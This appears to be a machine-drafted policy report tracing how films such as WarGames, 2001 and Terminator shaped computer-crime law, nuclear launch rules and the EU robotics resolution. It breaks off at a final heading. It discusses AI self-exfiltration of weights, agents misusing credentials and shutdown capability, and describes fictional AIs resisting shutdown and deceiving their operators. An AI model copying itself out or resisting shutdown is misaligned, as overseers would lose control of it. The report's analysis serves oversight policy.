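# Film-derived ideas of dangerous AI and their effect on policy

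## Three ideas from films, and what a threat model is

Stories about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) are much older than the technology, and most people, including lawmakers, encountered the stories first. Three ideas recur in them: a machine that hides in the network, a plug that somebody must pull in time, and a sentient machine that hates its makers. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. This report calls all three "film ideas", although the third also draws on a novel, a play and a short story.

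Traces of these ideas appear in the legislative record (bills, laws, resolutions, committee reports, hearing transcripts and floor debates), mainly in the United States and the European Union. AI researchers have worries that resemble each idea, in some cases closely. The policy question is whether a film idea led lawmakers to focus on the right problem, the wrong one, or no particular problem.

### The works behind the ideas

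*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) opens aboard a Russian submarine, where an AI called the Entity tricks the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo. The Entity then disappears into the world's networks. It can take over defence, intelligence and financial systems, and at one point it imitates a teammate's voice to send the hero the wrong way. The characters compete for the two halves of a key to the Entity's source code, which is still in the wreck. Whoever reaches the code can destroy or control the Entity.

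In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), a virus spreads through servers worldwide and the US military switches on Skynet, its new defence system, to remove it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3 Rise of the Machines*, Skynet created the virus to trick the military into granting it autonomy. The heroes race to a mountain bunker to destroy Skynet's core but find an old fallout shelter. Skynet has no core because it is software running on connected machines all over the planet. The two best-known hidden AIs therefore differ in whether they can be stopped at a single location, which is what a policymaker would most want to know.

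The classic off-switch scene is in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Two astronauts doubt the judgement of HAL, the computer that runs their ship, and climb into a pod where it cannot hear them to discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them, cuts the life support of the hibernating crew and locks the other astronaut, Bowman, outside. Bowman gets back in and pulls out HAL's modules one by one until it stops. In *Terminator 2* (1991), people panic when Skynet becomes self-aware and try to "pull the plug", but they fail. Skynet launches missiles at Russia, expecting the return strike to destroy its enemies at home.

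The resentful creation is the oldest of the three ideas. Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) set the pattern. Victor Frankenstein makes a living being and recoils from it, and the lonely creature takes revenge on the people Victor loves. Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and depicts a factory full of artificial workers made of flesh and blood rather than metal. One of them, Radius, refuses to work and tells Helena, the factory manager's wife, "I don't want a master," and then, "I want to be master over people."

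Radius's hatred of people results from a deliberate change to some of the Robots. The synopsis in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* explains that Helena had asked a scientist to modify them so that their souls might develop, and Radius is one of the newer kind. When the scientist, Dr Gall, examines Radius, he pricks its hand with a needle, threatens the Robot with destruction, and watches its pupils and heartbeat. He concludes that Radius may no longer be a Robot.

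The AI in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) shows the purest hatred. AM, a military supercomputer, gains sentience, finds itself trapped within the limits its programmers set, kills nearly everyone, and keeps five people alive to torture them. The motive in *Ex Machina* (2014) is harder to identify. Ava, a humanoid robot in a technology executive's locked house, wins over a visiting programmer, escapes with his help, kills the executive and leaves the programmer shut inside. The executive says Ava only pretended to care for the programmer. Ava may hate its maker, but a desire to escape would also explain everything it does.

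The pseudonymous essayist skluug reviewed the dialogue of the *Terminator* films and found that Skynet is not motivated by hatred of humans, the usual reason people give for dismissing film comparisons. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular subject. In the first film Skynet "saw all people as a threat"; in the second it reacts to an attempt to shut it down. Researchers would call Skynet's survival an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing because it helps with almost any other aim. A system with a task to finish has some reason to avoid shutdown whether or not it feels anything.

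HAL fits this reading less neatly than skluug suggests. The film leaves HAL's motives open, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel gives a different one. In the novel, HAL has a general duty to report accurately but specific orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and killing the crew would leave nobody to lie to. This story about contradictory instructions is still much closer to what researchers call misalignment (a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended) than to a story about rage.

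### The same stories as threat models

A threat model describes what could cause harm, by what means and steps, and where someone could stop it. The term comes from computer security, but the method can be used in other fields. In a threat model for a hospital pharmacy, the actor might be a thief, the capability a copied staff badge, the route from the loading dock to the drug cabinet, and the harm stolen opioids. The hospital could stop the thief at the badge system, the dock door or the cabinet lock. If it knew only that "thieves are dangerous", it wouldn't know what equipment to buy or which staff to train.

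Here are the three film ideas in that form, with the gaps marked.

| Film idea | Actor | Capability | Route | Harm | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI | The Entity; Skynet in *Terminator 3* | Control of almost any connected system | Escape into "the network". **Blank:** what hardware runs it, and why the owners do not notice | Deception, nuclear attack | The Entity: source code in one wreck. Skynet: **blank** |
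| Off-switch | HAL; Skynet in *Terminator 2* | Control of life support or nuclear weapons | The system learns that people mean to disconnect it and acts first | A dead crew; nuclear war | HAL: modules that a person can pull out. Skynet: **blank** (what was the plug?) |
| Resentful machine | Frankenstein's creature, Radius, AM, perhaps Ava | Strength, numbers, weapons or persuasion | Suffering or contempt leads to revolt. **Blank:** what in a machine produces feeling | Revenge, up to extinction | Mostly **blank** |

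The off-switch row is the fullest. For both HAL and Skynet, the best time to intervene was long before anyone tried to switch them off, when people decided what to connect them to. The famous scenes tend to obscure this. HAL could kill the crew because the ship's designers had given it control of the airlocks and life support. Skynet had the missiles because, in the first film's words, it was "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all".

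*R.U.R.* also contains more than its famous revolt. Governments buy Robots as soldiers, and Helena's nurse reads out a newspaper report that those soldiers have killed over seven hundred thousand civilians, evidently on their commander's orders. Universities petition to restrict production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering. Dr Gall explains that nobody dares to propose stopping altogether because "it's more convenient to get your work done by the Robots". Capek thus described an economic route to harm and an economic point of intervention, neither of which requires a Robot that hates people.

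### What an AI model is, physically

Most of the blanks concern hardware and access, so it helps to know what there is to find, copy or switch off.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the numbers, and after that anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The largest models that companies offer for download have around a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is a terabyte and would take about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The file does nothing by itself. To answer a user, a computer has to put the user's text through the weights and calculate the reply a fragment at a time, a process called inference. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, inference takes a group of specialised processors working closely together, normally in a data centre, where they use a lot of electricity that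 somebody has to pay for.

A company with millions of users loads the same weights onto many such groups of processors, often in several data centres, so no single machine is "the AI". Each running copy handles many conversations at once, and stopping one does not stop the others. Stopping every copy does not delete the file of weights.

A model that only answers questions can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. An agent, by contrast, is a model inside a program that passes the model's output to software tools (a web browser, a command line, an email account), returns the results to the model, and repeats this for many steps. What an agent can do depends heavily on its tools and its credentials, the passwords and access keys that people have given it or that it comes across while working.

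Destroying the Entity's source code in one submarine would achieve little against a present-day model with copies elsewhere, and defenders would need to guard the weights rather than the code. *Terminator 3* is right that software need not have a core, but for now it overstates how easily such software could run on ordinary computers. A large model split across thousands of them would have to pass data over slow connections for every fragment of text. A stray copy would run far better on rented or stolen capacity in a data centre, where the owner could detect it through logs and invoices.

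Both films also merge two events that a threat model has to separate. In the first, self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights to machines its developer does not control. In the second, an agent with the right credentials can do damage inside somebody else's systems while its weights stay where the developer put them. Either event could be part of a loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot promptly stop it. The two events need different defences, since limits on large outgoing transfers would catch the first but do little about the second.

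The off-switch in films corresponds to what specialists call shutdown capability, the technical and organisational means to stop a model running. In politics it is called a "kill switch". When many copies of a model run in many buildings, stopping it depends more on access controls and on who has the authority to give the order than on physically unplugging a machine. Physical facts settle very little about whether a machine is resentful. A software model has no pupils or heartbeat for someone like Dr Gall to examine, and nobody can tell from its weights whether it has feelings, but a misaligned agent can do the same harm with or without them.

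### How a story gets into the record

Lawmakers and witnesses use fiction in four ways, and they are worth separating because they carry very different weight.

A film can act as a trigger, prompting an official who watches it to ask whether its events could happen. A White House aide said in 2023 that *Dead Reckoning* had added to President Joe Biden's worries about AI. A film can also serve as an illustration, when a speaker already has a mechanism in mind and uses a scene to explain it, but the argument doesn't depend on the film. For example, a witness might use HAL to show why a system with a mission could resist disconnection.

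Speakers who use a film reference as shorthand give a name in place of an argument. "Skynet" in a speech can mean autonomous weapons, an AI that escapes human control, or a military computer that the speaker distrusts, and listeners choose whichever meaning they like. US defence officials do something similar, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* describes their pop-culture references as "rhetorical repertoires" for explaining the stakes, risks and uses of military AI. The article warns that picturing war between Terminators may obscure the nearer uses of AI in data processing, analysis and decision support, which sound dull but will shape conflict sooner.

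The last use is as a foil, where the speaker names the film to say that the real danger is something else. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, did this on a podcast in 2021, calling it ridiculous to imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". A foil can distort a threat model as badly as the film does, even though it sounds more careful. skluug gives a good example. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article arguing that an AI disaster would not look like *Terminator*, and drew on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant power over resources generally, with control of the military as a central example, and that this part of his scenario "really is more like Terminator".

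The essay goes further and urges advocates to embrace the comparison, arguing that denying it is dishonest and short-sighted. There is less evidence for this advice than for the comparison itself. Anyone can check what Skynet says and does by watching the films, but skluug offers no data on whether "AI risk is like Terminator" would win over a sceptical audience.

### Telling help from harm

Film ideas should be judged by whether they direct attention, money or legal duties to a point where somebody can prevent harm, not by whether they are realistic. Suppose a legislature, with HAL in mind, orders every AI company to fit a cut-off switch in its main building. If the model also runs in four other buildings, the switch won't stop those copies, and the film has misled the legislature. If the same scene instead leads to a duty to show, in a yearly drill, that staff can stop every copy under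 the company's control, the film has helped, even though the drill looks nothing like the scene. If the scene produces only a good line in a hearing and no change in what anyone must do, it has neither helped nor hurt, unless the line used up time needed for a more immediate problem.

Showing that a film had any effect at all is harder. A senator who mentions Skynet may have formed a view years earlier, from briefings, and added the film so that reporters would quote the remark. A film could also have influenced a statute that doesn't mention it, because drafters take out colourful language. A clause on shutdown capability will not mention HAL even if its sponsor had HAL in mind. But such a clause may owe nothing to fiction, since factories had emergency stops on their machinery before Stanley Kubrick filmed *2001*.

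A film's effect on policy is hard to isolate, as the case of asteroids shows. In an interview that skluug quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that a comet's collision with Jupiter made the news, that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew public attention, and that this "coincided with getting the support" for work on asteroid preparedness. Ord calls the effort a real success story. But the comet and the films would both have raised support, and we can't tell from the sequence alone how much each contributed. *Terminator 3* also mattered politically, but as a showcase for Arnold Schwarzenegger in the year he ran for governor of California, which had nothing to do with controlling AI.

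Stronger evidence would be a dated series of events, confirmed by people who were in the room, in which someone with power sees the film, asks a question, gets an answer from staff, and signs or sponsors something that responds to that answer. Without such a record, a film's name in a transcript is mainly evidence of what the speaker expected listeners to recognise.

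## WarGames: from a 1983 film to computer-crime law and nuclear launch rules

*WarGames* probably comes closer than any other film to leaving such a record. It opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. President Ronald Reagan watched it the next evening, asked his top general about it four days later, and signed a directive on computer security in September 1984. A House subcommittee watched a clip at a hearing, and Congress later passed the first federal computer-crime law. Some of the links between these events are much stronger than others, although people usually describe them as a single chain of cause and effect.

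The film contains two separate threats, a hacker and a machine that controls nuclear missiles. David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, has his computer dial one telephone number after another in search of a games company. He reaches a military computer by accident and gets in with a password its designer left behind. The computer, WOPR, simulates nuclear wars, and the Air Force has recently given it control of the missiles because too many officers failed to turn their launch keys in a drill. Lightman picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR plays it on the real warning screens and then starts working out the launch codes. It does this to win the game, not out of malice. Nobody dares shut it down, because the computers in the missile silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of headquarters and launch the missiles.

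In *WarGames*, a person breaks into a computer and a computer gains control of a weapon. Congress legislated on computer break-ins within a year and a half of the film's release, but took about forty years to legislate on computer control of nuclear launches.

### The question and the directive

Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's two writers, called Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. As a boy, he had served the Reagans hors d'oeuvres at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, describes watching the film with the Reagans at Camp David on 4 June. The room was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's physician, referring to the scene in which Lightman gets a payphone to work with the ring top of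 a soda can, replied that it could and that he had done it himself.

The rest of the story comes mostly from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. On 8 June, at a White House meeting that included members of Congress, Reagan put down his index cards, told the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing was possible. A week later, Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." His answer had come from Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos, studies and working groups that ended in the directive.

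Later writers mostly repeat Kaplan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) takes the White House scene from Kaplan's book and credits the film with both the directive and the anti-hacking law. Its writer, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, also makes the largest claims for the film's influence in MEL Magazine's oral history. Weinberg independently confirms the screening and recalls that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. The general's reply, and the claim that everything else followed from it, depend on Kaplan's account.

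Latham answered quickly because specialists had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, had published a paper on it in 1967. As Kalat summarises it in *Nervous System*, Ware worried that a computer network is only as secure as its weakest part. Lasker and his co-writer consulted Ware for the script, and their film brought his warning to the president. Ware had told them that the air defence command, NORAD, was wrong to call its computers unreachable from outside, because staff left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends.

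Reagan signed the directive, known as NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) doesn't mention the film, which is unsurprising in a directive, but its drafting history doesn't either. A CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983, attached to an early White House draft, describes the work as a revision of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A National Security Council staffer had convened a working group, which first met on 29 August, and the NSA had supplied the draft. The CIA officer who filled in the sheet noted that adding computers to the old policy greatly widened its scope, and that the NSA's proposed role was "controversial".

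Those dates fit Kaplan's account, since the group met about twelve weeks after Reagan's question. They fit equally well with an ordinary bureaucratic revision in which an agency used the occasion to seek more authority. Notes the CIA kept over the following winter make it harder to believe that Reagan's curiosity drove the work. The CIA's deputy director persuaded the drafters to remove computer security and cover only communications. If Reagan's curiosity had been the driving force, computer security should have been the part least likely to be cut. In February 1984 CIA staff learned that the NSA had written a new draft containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". Reagan may well have made the subject more urgent, but the agencies fought among themselves over what the text would say.

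The final directive also differed from the film in the threats it named, which were foreign intelligence services, terrorist groups and criminals rather than curious teenagers. It made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, with authority to examine systems for weaknesses and approve security standards. It included nothing about who, or what, could launch a missile. David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly modelled Lightman, told MEL Magazine that the film led both superpowers to take systems offline and put more humans in the loop, but nothing in NSDD-145 supports that claim.

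### A clip, a teenager and a default password

The evidence from Congress is firmer because Congress published a record of its work. A House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman of Kansas held three days of hearings in September and October 1983. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) confirms that members saw a short clip from *WarGames*, and says the clip illustrated the "relative ease" with which an unauthorised user could access a computer.

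The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old high-school senior. He belonged to the 414s, a group of young hackers from Wisconsin who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and reportedly at the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital. At Los Alamos, the hackers had created an account so that they could get back in, and named it "Joshua" after the password in the film. Patrick told a member of Congress that he first questioned the ethics of the hacking once the FBI knocked at his door.

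The Los Alamos break-in was much less dramatic than the plot of *WarGames*. The intruders used a standard password that the manufacturer had printed in the computer's manual and nobody at the laboratory had changed. Patrick told the subcommittee that million-dollar security measures were unnecessary and that common sense would stop most such break-ins. Ware, now a witness, pointed out that most systems let callers guess passwords indefinitely, and suggested that a computer could disconnect anyone who failed three or five times.

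Although the film was about a hacker and the press kept writing about hackers, the subcommittee concluded that the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the computers. Ware had testified that insiders who knew a system well had committed the great majority of recorded computer crimes. Donn Parker of SRI International, who collected such cases, listed a $21.3 million bank embezzlement in 1981 among the largest. The subcommittee recommended staff clearances, training, independent testing of security products and a national commission. Its staff drew on a 241-page study that the Congressional Research Service had finished in February 1983, four months before the film opened.

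The film served as an illustration here. The clip held people's attention, and the witnesses then moved the discussion to badly chosen passwords and dishonest employees.

### The computer-crime statutes

Computer-crime legislation developed separately and had also begun before the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal bill in 1977. Another bill, the Federal Computer Systems Protection Act, had a hearing in September 1982, and the House Committee on the Judiciary published the record under the same title in 1984. *Attacks on computers*, a paper from Los Alamos, reports that House members had introduced six more bills on the subject by the end of 1983. Congress would probably have passed some computer-crime law without *WarGames*, but the film and the 414s may have affected the timing and the kind of offender members had in mind.

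In its July 1984 report on the bill behind that year's statute, the House Judiciary Committee called *WarGames* a "realistic representation" of a personal computer's automatic dialling and access capabilities. The comment covered only dialling and logging in, which Lewis and others had been doing for years, and not a computer that starts wars. Bankston, in MEL Magazine, remembers it more broadly, as an endorsement of the film's picture of the threat. An encyclopedia entry on the law, *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, quotes the same report's warning that hackers could "trespass into both private and public computer systems".

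Congress passed the law in October 1984 as part of a larger crime package. It covered obtaining classified information, obtaining certain financial records, and interfering with government computers. The Department of Justice testified in 1985 that the House version had also included a computer-fraud offence, but that this was not in the parts that became law. The department opposed two new bills that would have filled such gaps, partly because they repeated drafting problems in the 1984 text.

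The 1986 amendments added offences for fraud, damaging data and trafficking in passwords (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986*, 1986). Congress limited the damage offence to outsiders, people with no permission to use the computer at all, and dropped a provision that could have criminalised federal employees who went beyond the files they were permitted to use. It had sensible reasons, since managers can discipline employees and a broad offence might have caught whistleblowers. But as a result, some of the most important provisions fitted an outsider like Lightman better than the embezzlers Parker had described.

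Critics have attacked the Act mainly for its vagueness. An essay in the hacker magazine Phrack argued that Congress had built the offences on "authorized" and "unauthorized access" without defining the terms, so people had to guess what was legal on networks run largely by custom. A wrong guess could lead to prosecution. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the programmer Aaron Swartz under the Act, among other laws, after he downloaded millions of academic articles through a university network. He died by suicide before trial. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. It ruled that people who are allowed to use a database do not "exceed authorized access" merely by using it for an improper purpose.

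The Act's defenders have a reasonable case. In the 1990s, the Senate Committee on the Judiciary argued that a dedicated statute made clear to police, computer owners and would-be intruders what was forbidden. Without it, prosecutors had to stretch laws written for other offences. Later amendments are also partly to blame for the law's excesses. In 1986, Congress protected a limited class of computers in which the federal government had an interest. The amendments extended the law to almost any machine connected to the internet, which made its undefined terms far more harmful.

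### The NSA's civilian role

NSDD-145 caused trouble sooner. Its drafters had trimmed the NSA's powers before Reagan signed it. An undated earlier draft would have let the NSA's director decide which computer-security standards the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, could issue. The final text gave that decision to a steering group of cabinet members and other senior officials. The government would encourage, advise and sometimes help private companies, but not give them orders. Kaplan writes that the original language would have put every computer in America under the NSA's gaze. The signed directive did not go that far, although the NSA was in a strong position to influence the standards.

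In November 1986 the alarm spread beyond civil-liberties lawyers. On 29 October John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, had issued a policy that built on the directive, without announcing it publicly. The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) defined "sensitive" information to include economic, financial, industrial and agricultural material, among much else. (MEL Magazine states that privacy concerns stopped the directive's security committee from forming, but by this time the new structure was already issuing numbered policies.) The American Institute of Physics's *Making waves* describes how a Pentagon official explained the policy to a convention of database companies. She told them the question was no longer whether to protect information but "where will the controls be applied?" The president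 of one large database company wondered how firms could be expected to police their own customers. Scientists worried about access to published research.

Latham replied that "sensitive" only meant that information needed some protection and was not a new level of secrecy. Another Pentagon official insisted that the policy covered the government's own databases and links. The concern about espionage was also real, since the Senate's intelligence committee had just described a "staggering loss" of sensitive information to foreign services. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), from Congress's audit office, GAO, had called the original directive a positive step, broadly in line with what Glickman's subcommittee had recommended. The subcommittee had asked for central leadership and had suggested expanding the role of a Defense Department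 computer-security centre as one way to get it.

Congress accepted the directive's aim but changed who was in charge. The Computer Security Act of 1987 (H.R. 145) gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for standards and guidance on sensitive but unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas led the opposition to the NSA's civilian role. GAO noted in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that the directive already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose. A 1990 White House directive kept a similar structure but confined it to national security systems.

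If Reagan's question did help to start all this, it drew attention to a real weakness but also led to the NSA, an intelligence agency, having too large a part in fixing it for a few years. *WarGames* isn't much to blame for the NSA's role, since nothing in the plot suggests that the agency should be in charge of civilian computers.

### Who may launch

The film's rogue launch computer had no comparable effect on policy in the 1980s. Weinberg thinks the film reinforced Reagan's wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but flatly denies that films changed Reagan's nuclear policy. Lasker recalls a drink with General James Hartinger, the head of NORAD, whom the writers met while researching the script. Hartinger complained that the Defense Department kept trying to speed things up and get humans out of the loop. By Lasker's account, Hartinger had seen false alarms and slept well knowing that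 he was in charge. This is one screenwriter's memory of a conversation decades earlier, but it shows that at least one senior officer already took the issue seriously.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed to make a similar requirement legally binding with the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Their bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control" and launched nuclear weapons or selected targets for them. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

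Congress did put a weaker provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". A month earlier, after Biden met President Xi Jinping of China in Lima, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

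| Text | What humans must keep control of | Legal force | Does it reach false warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "informing and executing" presidential decisions | Executive policy | Yes, through "informing" |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | Launching and targeting | None; never enacted | No |
| Defence authorisation act, section 1638, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, but a statement of policy with no penalty | Not directly |
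| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political commitment | No |

The sponsors of the 2023 bill did not name *WarGames* or any other film when they announced it. Markey came closest, saying that humans alone should hold the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots". The bill's stated justification was existing Pentagon policy. A film may have made the danger easier for voters to picture, but no dated record links a film to the bill in the way that Reagan's Camp David screening of *WarGames* can be linked to his question to General Vessey.

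In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia both voted against it. The Lima statement still matters because it gives officials in Washington and Beijing a shared sentence to start from, though that sentence doesn't define control or provide a way to verify it.

### False warnings and the person in the loop

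All four texts would forbid WOPR's attempt to launch the missiles itself at the end of *WarGames*. They are much less useful against what happens just before, when the machine shows a nonexistent Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. A general has to decide whether to believe it, and WOPR's designer persuades him to wait. The bases shown as destroyed turn out to be undamaged.

Something very similar had already happened in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system and the displays showed a massive Soviet strike for several minutes. On 3 June 1980 the displays again reported incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Rogoway points out in *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* that a 46-cent computer part had caused this second alarm, and that the film opened exactly three years later. Officers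 dismissed the alarm because the numbers on the screens kept changing without any pattern and the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Moscow time, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Glickman's subcommittee opened its hearings in Washington later on 26 September and watched a scene from WarGames in which Matthew Broderick's character breaks into either a school computer or a military one. Nobody there could have known about Petrov, whose story stayed secret until the 1990s.

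The subcommittee's report does not identify the scene shown or the day of the screening, so only the opening of the hearings is certain to have happened on that date.

Having a person in the loop helped in each of these cases, but the officers also had something to check the warning against and some freedom to doubt it. Without those, a person adds much less. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and British investigators noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the shot, because the operators approved it.

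Nuclear decisions involve the same pressures at a far larger scale. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than fifteen minutes. Once officers have assessed the warning and reached the president, the president may have only a few minutes to decide. American commanders have said that they want AI to help people sort information and decide faster, while leaving the decision to a human. If such a system combined satellite and radar data and reported an attack with 97 per cent confidence, the president could still refuse to launch, and the wording of section 1638 would be satisfied, but almost all the president's information about the attack would have come through the system.

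AI could also make early warning safer. A system that recognised a faulty chip or a stray training tape in seconds would give people more time to think, which is a serious argument against a complete ban. But it would be hard to know how well such a system would work, because there is no data from real nuclear attacks to train or test it on, and false alarms are rare and tend to have new causes.

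A "human in the loop" rule is therefore worth having, but it needs to specify what the human gets. At a minimum, that means sensor evidence that has not passed through the same AI system, a plain account of the system's uncertainties, and procedures that let an officer report doubt without being punished for delay. Of the four texts, only the 2022 review contains a word, "informing", that could support such requirements. Commanders could also test for over-trust by including false alarms in exercises and recording how many the officers reject. In *WarGames* the Air Force runs the opposite test, counting the officers who won't turn their keys, and then replaces them with a computer.

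## The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution largely about who should pay when a robot causes damage. Its first lettered paragraph refers to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. Parliament also reprinted Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in the resolution, asked designers to fit kill switches, and suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". By contrast, Reagan's security directive does not mention *WarGames*, and the American texts on nuclear launches do not mention any film.

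The resolution had no legal force of its own. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one. The Commission may refuse such a request if it gives reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explains. The resolution passed by a large majority, but sources differ on the count. The EU Reporter article, a reprint of the Parliament's press release, gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the Parliament's official procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

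### Frankenstein and the kill switch

The adopted text of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) begins with recitals, lettered paragraphs that give the reasons for what follows. Recital A states that from Frankenstein's monster onwards "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". Recital B discusses real robots and why legislators should start thinking about them. The stories only introduce that point, and none of the later proposals depends on them. The stories also don't share a warning, since Shelley's creature, Čapek's Robots and, in some versions, the Golem, a clay servant from Jewish legend, turn on people, while Pygmalion's statue comes to life and marries him.

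Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Socialist who drafted the text, told the robot-law researcher Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she had studied Latin, Greek and French literature and worked as a teacher until 1989. This background may be enough to explain the text's reference to Pygmalion.

An annex to the resolution contains a model "licence" for robot designers, and one of its thirteen points asks them to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The word "obvious" suggests that the purpose is to let a person standing next to a robot see how to stop it. The licence contains nothing about robots that resist being stopped. Paragraph 39 of the resolution treats switching off as a danger, warning that somebody could put a patient's life at risk by hacking or switching off a device inside the patient's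 body. The same danger appears in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where HAL kills hibernating crew members by shutting off their life support.

### Asimov's laws

A footnote to the resolution lists Asimov's laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. A later "zeroth" law forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

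Recital T says that designers, producers and operators must regard Asimov's laws as directed at them, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. The aim was evidently to make clear that duties rest on people, but the laws were a strange way to do it, since a manufacturer can't do much with a rule that a robot must protect its own existence.

The recital is right about the engineering. No sensor measures "harm", and to check whether it was complying, a robot would have to predict the consequences of everything it did or failed to do. Present-day AI models add another difficulty because developers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A developer can put Asimov's laws in a model's instructions, or train it to follow them, but cannot guarantee that it will do so in a new situation.

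Even a robot that followed the laws perfectly would get into trouble. The footnote cites Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942, though the footnote gives 1943), in which the second and third laws conflict. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their shelter from overheating, but gas near the selenium pool would destroy Speedy. The men gave the order casually, so Speedy's drive to obey it is weak, and its makers had strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive.

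In an invented example, the order pulls Speedy forward with a constant strength of 5, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100 divided by its distance from the pool in metres. Speedy advances at 50 metres, where the push is 2, and retreats at 10 metres, where the push is 10. At 20 metres both forces equal 5, so Speedy circles the pool at that distance while the men run out of time.

The footnote words the laws as a strict ranking, which would remove the stalemate. Obedience would then outrank survival, and Speedy would walk into the gas. If the gas destroyed it before it got back, the men would have neither robot nor selenium. Speedy does not know that their lives depend on the errand. In the story, one of them walks out into the heat, and the sight of a human in danger triggers the first law, which overrides everything else.

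Asimov's laws are also of little use in court. A judge needs to know who owed a duty, how careful that person had to be and what the victim can recover, and the laws don't specify any of this. Read literally, the first law would stop a surgical robot from making an incision. Safety law usually deals with how much risk is acceptable and who can reduce it, and the rest of the resolution is mostly about those questions.

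### Who pays

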